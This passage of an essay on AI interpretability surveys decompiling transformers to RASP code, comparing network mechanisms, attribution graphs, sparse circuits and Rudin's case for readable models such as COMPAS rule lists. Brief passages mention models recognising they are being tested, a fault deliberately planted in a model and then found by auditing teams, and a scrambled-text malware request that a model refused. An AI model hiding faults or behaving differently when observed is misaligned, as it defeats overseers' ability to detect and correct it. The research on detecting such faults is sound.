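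The experiment tests only whether the structure can be recovered. The random programs have no purpose, and their variables have names like `var4`, so there were no meaningful names to recover. Thurnherr and Riesen think the recovered programs should not be called human-readable, because a person can need some minutes to work out what even 5 to 12 lines do. They did not test this on readers. If they are right, RASP code without meaningful names or a purpose can be hard to understand at a dozen lines, whereas the three-line car controller, with its named sensors, is easy to follow. A synthesized program may well have the same problem, since an automatic search does not select for helpful names.

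The decompiler is also much larger than the networks it can translate, with about 1,000 times as many weights. At that ratio, translating a network with a billion weights would require a decompiler with a trillion.

### Do two networks work in the same way?

A less ambitious goal is to find out whether two networks use the same method, without identifying the method. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call this "interpretive equivalence" and propose a way to estimate it.

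They first make variants of each network by changing only parts that don't affect its output, so each variant works in the same way as the original. They then compare one network, A, with one of its own variants and with the other network, B. They measure closeness by how well a linear formula can convert the internal values of one network into those of another. If A and B use the same method, A's variant should be closer to A than B is in about half of the comparisons. If they use different methods, the variant should be closer in nearly all of them. They repeat the comparisons with A and B swapped. The score is 1 when a network's own variant is closer in exactly half of the comparisons, and 0 when it is closer in all of them. If it were closer in 12 out of 20, the score would be 0.8.

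To test whether the score tracks real differences, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose methods they already knew, so they wrote six programs in RASP and made 100 networks from each, with different sizes and weights. Each program decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, which is enough because a sorted list that alternates has no repeats, and ten different numbers from 1 to 10 must be the full set. The other two programs look for duplicates by comparing or counting. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time.

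Networks built from the same program scored high against each other. Networks built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and those built from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected both the exact program and its broad family, and no one could have identified either from the networks' answers.

Sun and Toneva also tried the score on two families of trained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The task was to complete sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had analyzed the models and found that each family does this in its own way. The scores were consistent with that finding, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why two of the smaller Pythia models scored closer to GPT-2 than the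 other Pythia models did.

The scores are hard to compare across tests. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 labelling parts of speech, the score was 0.48, slightly higher than for two different sorting programs. This doesn't mean that predicting text and labelling parts of speech are more alike than the two sorting programs are.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that a match between two networks doesn't by itself explain either one, so someone still has to interpret one of them. They hope researchers can study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works the same way. A network compiled from readable code would be even better for this comparison because its explanation already exists, but someone would first have to write a program that uses the same method as the trained network.

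### How much do compiled networks resemble trained ones?

Compiled weights are far tidier than trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and internal values in a Tracr network are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its capacity for the task. A method for reading weights may succeed on such a network by exploiting this tidiness. Thurnherr and Riesen list the same difference as an obstacle to using their decompiler on trained networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use a different method to extract programs from small trained transformers.

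Trained networks may also solve a task in a way the programmer did not think of. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written RASP programs. The trained attention patterns matched the program's when the task was to count how often each letter occurs, with a special marker at the start of the input. They matched only in part when the task was to reverse a string. The head that moves the letters did what the program does, but the network found the string's length in another way. The sorting program needs two layers, yet networks with one layer were still 99% accurate, apparently because they counted how often each of the few possible letters occurred. When training also rewarded the networks for copying the program's attention patterns, they learned to do so on the three harder tasks tested. A transformer can therefore implement the readable solution,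 but ordinary training doesn't always lead to it.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make test networks that are messy like trained ones but still have a known structure. They start with a compiled network and assign each of its working parts to a part of a new, larger network. To train the new network, they run it on one input but replace the values of one part with those from a second input. They do the same in the compiled network and penalise any difference between the two outputs. Parts with no assigned role may still do some of the computation, so Gupta and colleagues also replace the values of those parts and penalise the new network if its output changes.

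This method produced 86 small transformers, 85 of them from RASP programs. In the example shown, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. The new networks also resembled trained networks more than Tracr networks did in how they responded to a standard tool for finding a network's working parts. Those parts seemed harder to find in the new networks than in Tracr networks.

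The known structure may not be entirely correct, as Gupta and colleagues concede, because setting the values of an unassigned part to zero, instead of transplanting them from another input, can change the output. Many researchers, however, consider setting values to zero an unreliable test. The structure is also coarse. It shows which attention heads and feed-forward layers perform the computation, but not how each of them encodes its variables, which was the hardest information to recover from the rotated and compressed networks.

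These networks have helped show which of two automatic methods is better at finding a network's working parts. The methods had performed about equally in earlier tests on a handful of networks that people had analysed by hand. On 16 of the new networks, the method that changes parts of the network and observes the effect clearly beat the one that learns which parts it can switch off.

The new networks are still very small, and each runs a single algorithm, so they have too few features to show superposition. A language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into the same weights. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat success on their benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for a method to find the right parts of a language model.

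## How far can large language models be read, as code or as networks?

Nobody has a readable program that does what a large language model does, so researchers study these models one part at a time. Some write code that imitates individual parts of a network. Others look for parts that people can name, or train networks in which such parts are easier to find. A fair comparison has to include the tools for reading networks directly, because almost any code seems clear compared with a bare table of weights.

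### Python for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used one language model to write Python for the attention heads of four others. BERT-base and GPT-2-small have 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B has 704 and Llama-3B has 672. BERT processes text in both directions, while the other three process it from left to right.

For a sentence of ten tokens (words or parts of words), a head's attention weights form a ten-by-ten table called the attention pattern, and each row adds up to 1. Hayes and colleagues wanted a Python function that takes only the sentence and returns this table. A simple function might put all the weight on the previous token or the first token.

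The researchers ran each model on simple children's stories and recorded the patterns of its attention heads. For each head, they listed the largest 2.5% of the attention weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a function that would reproduce the pattern. They scored the function, showed Claude where it did best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better on new sentences. Producing the programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150.

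The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. If $A$ is the head's pattern and $\hat{A}$ is the program's, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Suppose an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first. Adding up the smaller of the two weights for each token gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3. The IoU is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or 0.54, even though the program has put 70% of the weight in the right place. By the same arithmetic, an IoU of 70% means that about 82% of the weight is in the right place.

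Hayes and colleagues then compared each head with every program in the library. A program written for a different head fitted better than the head's own program for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, choosing from the whole library raised the mean score from 28% to 67%. These means come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives higher means for the best programs, at 74% for TinyLlama, 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama. Perhaps many heads do similar things, so one good program fits many of them. But the result also means that Claude was rather bad at describing the particular head it had data on, and that much of the fit came from having a large library to choose from.

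### Putting the programs into the model

A program can match a head's pattern without performing the same function in the model, so Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in the running models with programs, starting with the best-matched heads. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong kind raised it by more than 1,000% with less than a tenth of the heads replaced, so the choice of program for each head clearly matters.

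It also matters how much the replaced heads contribute to the model. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them did, at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the best-matched heads are largely "attention sinks", which put most of their weight on the first token. These are easy to describe in code, but they contribute very little.

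On six multiple-choice tests, the models did about as well as before when programs replaced 30–40% of their heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do, but their deletion test makes this hard to accept. GPT-2 scored about the same with heads deleted as with heads replaced, up to roughly half of its heads, and TinyLlama did so up to about a third. Each test had only 200 questions, so chance could easily move a score by three or four percentage points. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama are better evidence that some of the programs do something useful.

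### What the programs leave out

An attention pattern determines where a head copies from, but what it copies and what later layers do with it still depend on the weights. Each layer of GPT-2 has about $12d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Computing the attention patterns takes $2d^2$ of them and copying takes another $2d^2$. The remaining $8d^2$ are in the feed-forward part, which programs for attention patterns leave unchanged. Programs that perfectly reproduced every head's attention pattern would therefore replace only a sixth of the weights in the layers, and programs for a quarter of the heads would replace about 4%.

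The programs also don't explain why a head matters. If a program correctly predicts that a head attends from "it" back to "the dog", a reader learns that information about the dog probably moves to "it", but not what that information is or how it affects the next word. The programs themselves may be partly opaque, since they can call spaCy, a language-processing library that analyzes grammar with a trained network.

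Many attention heads don't have a good program. Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial fraction score below 60%, and most of BERT's heads score low. Huang and colleagues' decompiler produces programs for whole transformers, but only small ones.

### Naming the features of a network

Researchers at Anthropic have concentrated on the feed-forward layers, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things because of superposition. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of these layers with many more units, and penalised it for having many active at once. The new units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were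 active on an average token.

Replacing the feed-forward layers with the features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it, so the two may agree at a different rate on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, they added back whatever the replacement model's features had missed at each layer and kept the original model's attention patterns. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections. They then calculated how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activity by the weight between them. The result is an attribution graph, with features and corrections as nodes and contributions as links.

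*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. To check the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the graph describes a real step in the original network, since the researchers could predict the effect of changing it.

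Most graphs are much messier than this account suggests. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. After automatic pruning, it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and further pruning makes it less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness by how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. To fit a diagram on a page, the researchers label features and group them by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

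The graphs take the attention patterns as given, which sometimes leaves out the interesting part. In one example, the model answers "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945. The Python programs can't fill this gap because they predict attention patterns from the text, and an explanation would have to start from the features that lead the network to attend to the right answer.

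Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, later reviewed the method. Several teams had rebuilt it for openly available models and reproduced many of the findings, including the Texas step in Gemma-2-2B. Researchers had also proposed extending the method to cover attention. But many graphs still had too many corrections for anyone to trace the important steps.

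### Networks with very few connections

Another way to get readable parts is to change how the network is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

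The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, an automatic search removed as much of the network as it could while keeping the error below a fixed limit. At that limit, the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuit that remained was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well overall.

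The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 links, and it uses a method that a programmer might well choose. One unit in the first feed-forward layer responds to any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening quote and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing quote the model predicts.

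For another task, the network has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is above a threshold. This is a poor way to count because the average depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but only 0.01 among 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would wrongly use a single bracket if a nested list was long enough, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it use two for a flat list. Both predictions were right, and long nested lists also caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is one of the harder tests of understanding, and Gao and colleagues did it by reading the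 network.

Sparse networks are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of the same ability. Making a network of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse networks to ever become as efficient as ordinary ones. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

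The researchers also tried to explain an existing ordinary network by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of one into those of the other. When they changed the quote type in the sparse network and carried the change across through the bridges, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce a single quote. They describe these results as preliminary.

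A circuit for one task also doesn't explain what its weights do on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by trying to describe single weights in the feed-forward layers. They removed a weight, found the places in a large sample of text where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model for a short Python function that picks out such places. For example, a function might return true only at tokens such as "200" and "201".

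They then tested each function on new text. Restoring the weight only where the function is true had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The function also had to be false at least half the time, to rule out descriptions that fit almost anything. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse networks, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably, and 9.6% did in a second sparse network. In two ordinary networks, 1.5% and 0.4% passed.

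Sparse training therefore helps a lot, but even in the better network, the method found no reliable description for about 85% of the nonzero weights. Some of these weights have such small effects that the failure hardly matters, but the method found reliable descriptions for only about a quarter of the weights with large effects. The functions also describe only *when* a weight matters, so a reader still has to find out what it contributes.

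### Code and circuits on the same terms

| | Number of parts | Fidelity | Inputs covered | Human labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention programs (Hayes and colleagues) | 1,664 programs across four models | At best, 16% higher perplexity with a quarter of heads replaced | Any text, though the patterns came from children's stories | None, since a language model writes and sorts the programs |
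| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | Often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links after pruning | 50% for the features alone; exact with corrections | One prompt per graph | Labels and groups made by hand |
| Sparse circuits (Gao and colleagues) | 12 nodes and 9 links for closing a string | Right answer gets a probability of about 86% | One task per circuit | About a day per circuit |

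The fidelity figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three methods. The perplexity figure is for models that keep three quarters of their original heads and all their original feed-forward layers. The 50% figure is for a model with every feed-forward layer replaced, a much harder test. The sparse circuits come from small networks trained to be readable.

Code does better in the column on inputs, because a circuit found on one template supports only narrow conclusions. In the string task, the input stops where a quote should come next, so the network only has to choose which kind. The circuit explains that choice, but not how the network recognises that a string should end. The search also held the removed parts at their average values. On other text those parts vary, and some nodes in the circuit respond to other things as well. So the circuit can't be used to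 predict what the network will do with, say, a quote inside a comment.

A program that accepts any text may be wrong, but a reader can find out where by running it on new examples. An attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt, so it can't be run on another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to execution traces, since they show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. In the terms used earlier for decision trees, a graph makes tracing easier, but understanding the whole model takes further work.

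Addition also shows how much work can remain after features are labeled. In the 18-layer test model, 2,931 features play a prominent part in adding two-digit numbers. Many of them act like entries in a lookup table, for example, responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. If so, the network may use a fairly compact rule that the transcoder has broken up into thousands of special cases, and a reader could label every feature without finding the rule.

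A feature's name can also be imprecise or wrong. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They tried twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and no single feature was active on all of them. Each feature was active in only some of the contexts, and nobody knew exactly which. Even for arithmetic, where they could check every case, they mislabelled several features at first.

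Even if all the labels are right, the number of links is a problem. At the ten seconds per item allowed for the 10,000-node tree, a graph with 20,000 links, which explains one token of output, would take about 56 hours to read. Reading labels for 30 million features at the same rate would take more than 40 working years. A long program with well-named variables has the same problem, but its reader can ignore functions that share no data with the one being studied. A network's features all read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them. Many of these weights connect features that are never active together, and a reader can't tell from the weights alone which ones to ignore.

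### Is complete reverse engineering a realistic goal?

Researchers disagree about how far large language models can be read. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that within 5 to 10 years researchers could use interpretability to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He compared this to an MRI scan and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. His optimism rested largely on the work on features and circuits. He acknowledged that Anthropic had found only about 30 million features, out of perhaps a billion or more concepts.

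In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had said in an interview that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", according to excerpts in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees, though he thought partial understanding was already useful for safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers studying whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested had more success simply pushing the model's internal numerical values in one direction than using more complex methods.

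Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected to the project earlier and more bluntly in a May 2025 essay, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites the essay but is itself about extracting circuits, so the criticism has not ended that line of research.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied to the DeepMind team that nobody can say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a reason to let some people keep trying, but it doesn't make success more likely. Some researchers who published in 2026 still have the larger goal. Hayes and colleagues hope for a complete description of a language model in code, which researchers could read and modify like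 any other algorithm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to the most advanced models, once someone finds a way to divide ordinary networks into readable parts.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than it may seem, because diagnosing a fault in a model doesn't require a complete description of the model. In one Anthropic experiment, a team planted a hidden fault in a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. They could ignore everything in the model unrelated to the fault.

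Someone who wants to show that a model has *no* such fault can't ignore the part that the features don't capture, because the fault might be there. That part is largest for unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a scrambled-text request for malware. On the scrambled words, almost every node in the graph was a correction, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The evidence so far supports Nanda's pessimism about guarantees. Better tools may shrink the unexplained part, but Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would be just as much of a problem for code.

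## Does a small readable model usually perform as well?

An organisation could avoid using a large network instead of trying to read one. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that for decisions about parole, credit or medical treatment, developers should train a model that people can read rather than a black box that someone explains afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

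### Rudin's argument

Her first premise is that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful. By explanations she means simpler models that imitate the black box, much as an extracted program does. If the imitation always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees 90% of the time misrepresents the original in one case in ten, and the person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

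Even an imitation that agrees with the original model almost everywhere may use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in these data, so the simple model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

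Rudin goes too far when she says that explanations must be wrong. The two-unit network discussed earlier has an equivalent rule that is both exact and readable. She could reply that the rule makes the network unnecessary.

The second premise is that an accurate and simple model often exists. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always comes at the expense of interpretability. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data, which they then corrected. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team won a prize with a readable model instead, and she reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on those data.

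Rudin concludes that regulators could forbid black boxes for some high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only make sellers report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but this is one researcher's experience, mostly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

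### Three rules against COMPAS

Her main example comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their program, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then rules. From records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will face a new charge within two years ("priors" are previous offences):

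```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:        predict yes
else if age is 21-23 and priors = 2-3:  predict yes
else if priors > 3:                     predict yes
else:                                   predict no
```

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\text{mistakes}}{n} + \lambda K,$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the training data, $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. In most of their work on these data, Angelino and colleagues trained on about 6,200 people with $\lambda = 0.005$, so an extra rule had to prevent at least 31 mistakes to be worth adding. They had about 122 candidate conditions, which can form nearly 1.8 million different lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and works out the best value that any continuation could reach. If that can't beat the best complete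 list so far, it drops the whole branch. Once no branches remain, it has proved that no list made from these conditions does better on the training data. It usually finds the best list in seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes.

Angelino and colleagues repeated this ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. On average, the rule lists were right about 66.5% of the time and COMPAS about 66.0%. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from one test to another, so the difference means little. The lists also varied slightly, so the 66.5% describes the accuracy of the method, not just the printed list. Neither model is very accurate, since always predicting no new charge would be right 54% of the time.

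The list is easy to understand by any of the five tests. A reader can see that a man with no priors gets a "yes" at 20 and a "no" at 21, and that the seriousness of the current charge doesn't affect the result. According to Rudin, it doesn't affect the COMPAS score either, but many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

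However, COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin acknowledges that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Beating it therefore shows that secrecy does not make it more accurate, but not that rules can match a complicated model. Angelino and colleagues did find that their rule lists were as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

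Newer evidence comes from Catalonia, whose prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained two replacements on about 10,000 releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. One is a scoring system that adds up whole-number points. The other is CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and which an outside audit had recommended. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among people who reoffended and the accuracy among those who didn't, was 70.0% for the scoring system and 70.7% for CatBoost. Singh and Castillo required both models to raise the predicted risk when an input got worse, which may have slightly lowered CatBoost's accuracy.

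RisCanvi itself reached only 55.3% and missed 84% of those who reoffended. It is a logistic regression, which people usually consider readable, so a readable form doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone still has to find a good model of that form, and Singh and Castillo had 17 times as much data as RisCanvi's developers.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Many datasets allow many different models that are about equally accurate. If $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of models, $L_S(h)$ is the share of mistakes that model $h$ makes on dataset $S$, and $\hat{h}$ is the best model in the class, then the Rashomon set is

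$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon, S) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L_S(h) \le L_S(\hat{h}) + \epsilon\}.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ determines how close to the best a model has to be. As an invented example, suppose 100 people are split into four groups of 25 by two yes/no facts, whether they are young and whether they have a long record.

| Rearrested, out of 25 | Neither | Young only | Record only | Both |
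|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy data | 5 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Clean data | 1 | 24 | 24 | 1 |

A model predicts yes or no for each group, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible models. On the noisy data, the best one predicts rearrest for people who are either young or have a long record, but not both. It makes 5 + 11 + 11 + 12 = 39 mistakes. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, the Rashomon set contains every model with at most 43 mistakes, which is six of the 16. Two of these, "predict rearrest if young" and "predict rearrest if there is a long record", need only one question and make 43 mistakes each.

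The same model is best on the clean data, but it makes only 4 mistakes. Changing its answer for any group adds 23 mistakes, so it is the only model in the Rashomon set. The one-question models make 50 mistakes, no better than guessing. Simple models did well on the noisy data because even the best model could gain little from the extra question.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models usually perform nearly as well as the best one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured this share on 19 datasets, and it clearly fell as the trees and linear models became more complex.

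Having many good models does not guarantee that one of them is simple, because a large Rashomon set could consist of slight variations on one complicated model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a simpler model exists, but only under certain assumptions. Rudin's version of the argument requires that simple models can approximate the complicated ones well, which depends on the problem. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a large Rashomon effect as typical of real tabular datasets, but notes that exceptions are easy to construct.

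Researchers can check how well small decision trees perform on a dataset, because they can list every good one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents an efficient way to do this and tests it on datasets that include COMPAS. A court or hospital can then choose a tree from the list for reasons besides performance, such as leaving out an input that it distrusts.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

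Rudin proposes replacing a network with a small readable model rather than translating the network into one, so someone who reads the three rules cannot be sure how an equally accurate network works.

In the noisy example, suppose a network has learned the best model, which makes 39 mistakes. The rule "predict rearrest if there is a long record" makes only four more, but it gives the opposite answer for everyone who is young, so its fidelity to the network is 50%. A program that reproduces this network has to use both age and record, even though a model that uses only one of them is almost as accurate. Similarly, Rudin's argument gives no reason to expect a readable program from a given network, since training may have produced one of the complicated models in the Rashomon set.

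In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how often models with similar accuracy disagree. They took the best linear model for the COMPAS data, which was wrong about a third of the time, and compared it with models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. One of these models gave a different answer from the best model for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one of them did. Across eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, that share ranged from 4% to 53%.

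They also proved that the best model and a competitor can disagree on at most a fraction $2L_S(\hat{h}) + \epsilon$ of the people. Noise in the data, which can let a simple model perform as well as a complex one, therefore also raises the limit on disagreement. For the COMPAS data, where the best model's error is 32.7%, the limit is about 66%. If the best model were wrong only 5% of the time, the limit would be 11%.

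Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia. They collected 78 scoring systems that were within one percentage point of the best on the training data. Two randomly chosen systems gave the same answer for a random person 91% of the time, although the points they gave individual inputs often differed considerably. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the remaining people were close to the threshold between "yes" and "no".

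The two results are compatible, because Marx and colleagues searched for the competitors that disagreed most, while Singh and Castillo averaged over the models that their search happened to keep. Singh and Castillo's models also had to treat groups similarly and respond to each input in the expected direction, which may have made them more alike. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 linear models by a standard method, the share of people affected in the COMPAS data fell from 44% to 10%. Two equally accurate models may therefore agree about most people, but a particular prisoner can't learn from an average whether a different model would have rated them as low risk. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the good models assigns.

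All these comparisons are between linear models, and a network and a rule list could differ more. If a bank uses a network to refuse loans, an equally accurate rule list can't show why the network refused a particular applicant. The bank needs a program with high fidelity to the network for that, and Rudin's first premise is a warning against trusting a less faithful one.

When many models perform equally well (a Rashomon set), a reader can learn only so much from any one of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set, because another training run could have produced an equally good network that works differently inside. The same limit applies to rule lists. The COMPAS rules show how one model predicts new charges but not what causes them, and Angelino and colleagues warn against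 using the rules to make policy.

A small change to the data affects the set of good models less than it affects which of them the training method picks. Altering $K$ of the $n$ records can raise a model's error rate by at most $K/n$ and reduce the lowest error rate of any model by at most $K/n$. Every model in the old set is therefore still within $\epsilon + 2K/n$ of the best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports tests on four datasets in which the old and new sets overlapped heavily once the tolerance was relaxed by this amount. An auditor could therefore expect to find much the same range of good models after a small change to the data, even if the training method picked a different one.

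### Tables, images and language

Almost all of this evidence comes from tables with a few dozen named columns. In 2018 Rudin limited her claim to data of this kind, with inputs that are already meaningful. In 2025 she instead separated noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, from problems with a definite answer, such as whether a picture contains a chair. She accepts that enormous networks dominate image recognition and language, but argues that they have made little difference to noisy problems because no further accuracy is possible there.

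Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the next word of a text is also uncertain, yet large networks predict it far better than any small readable model does. Rudin's earlier condition probably matters just as much. The number of previous offences is informative by itself, while a single pixel means almost nothing without the pixels around it. People have already done much of the work for a table by choosing what each column records, whereas an image network has to learn which features to use.

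For images, Rudin suggests building some interpretability into the network. Her group added a layer that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, the network might match its head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows in the training pictures and add up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A user can see which pictures the network compared, and these comparisons determine the answer. But this falls short of replacing the network with a program, because an ordinary network still computes the similarities, and a user can't read why it rates two throats as alike.

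Other researchers think the trade-off is real. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes many practitioners as unwilling to give up the accuracy of black boxes. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and he thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin replies that he was judging his own method, which picks one question at a time without searching for the best overall tree. Computers can now find small, accurate trees within minutes. She also counts more models as simple than she thinks Breiman did, including anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

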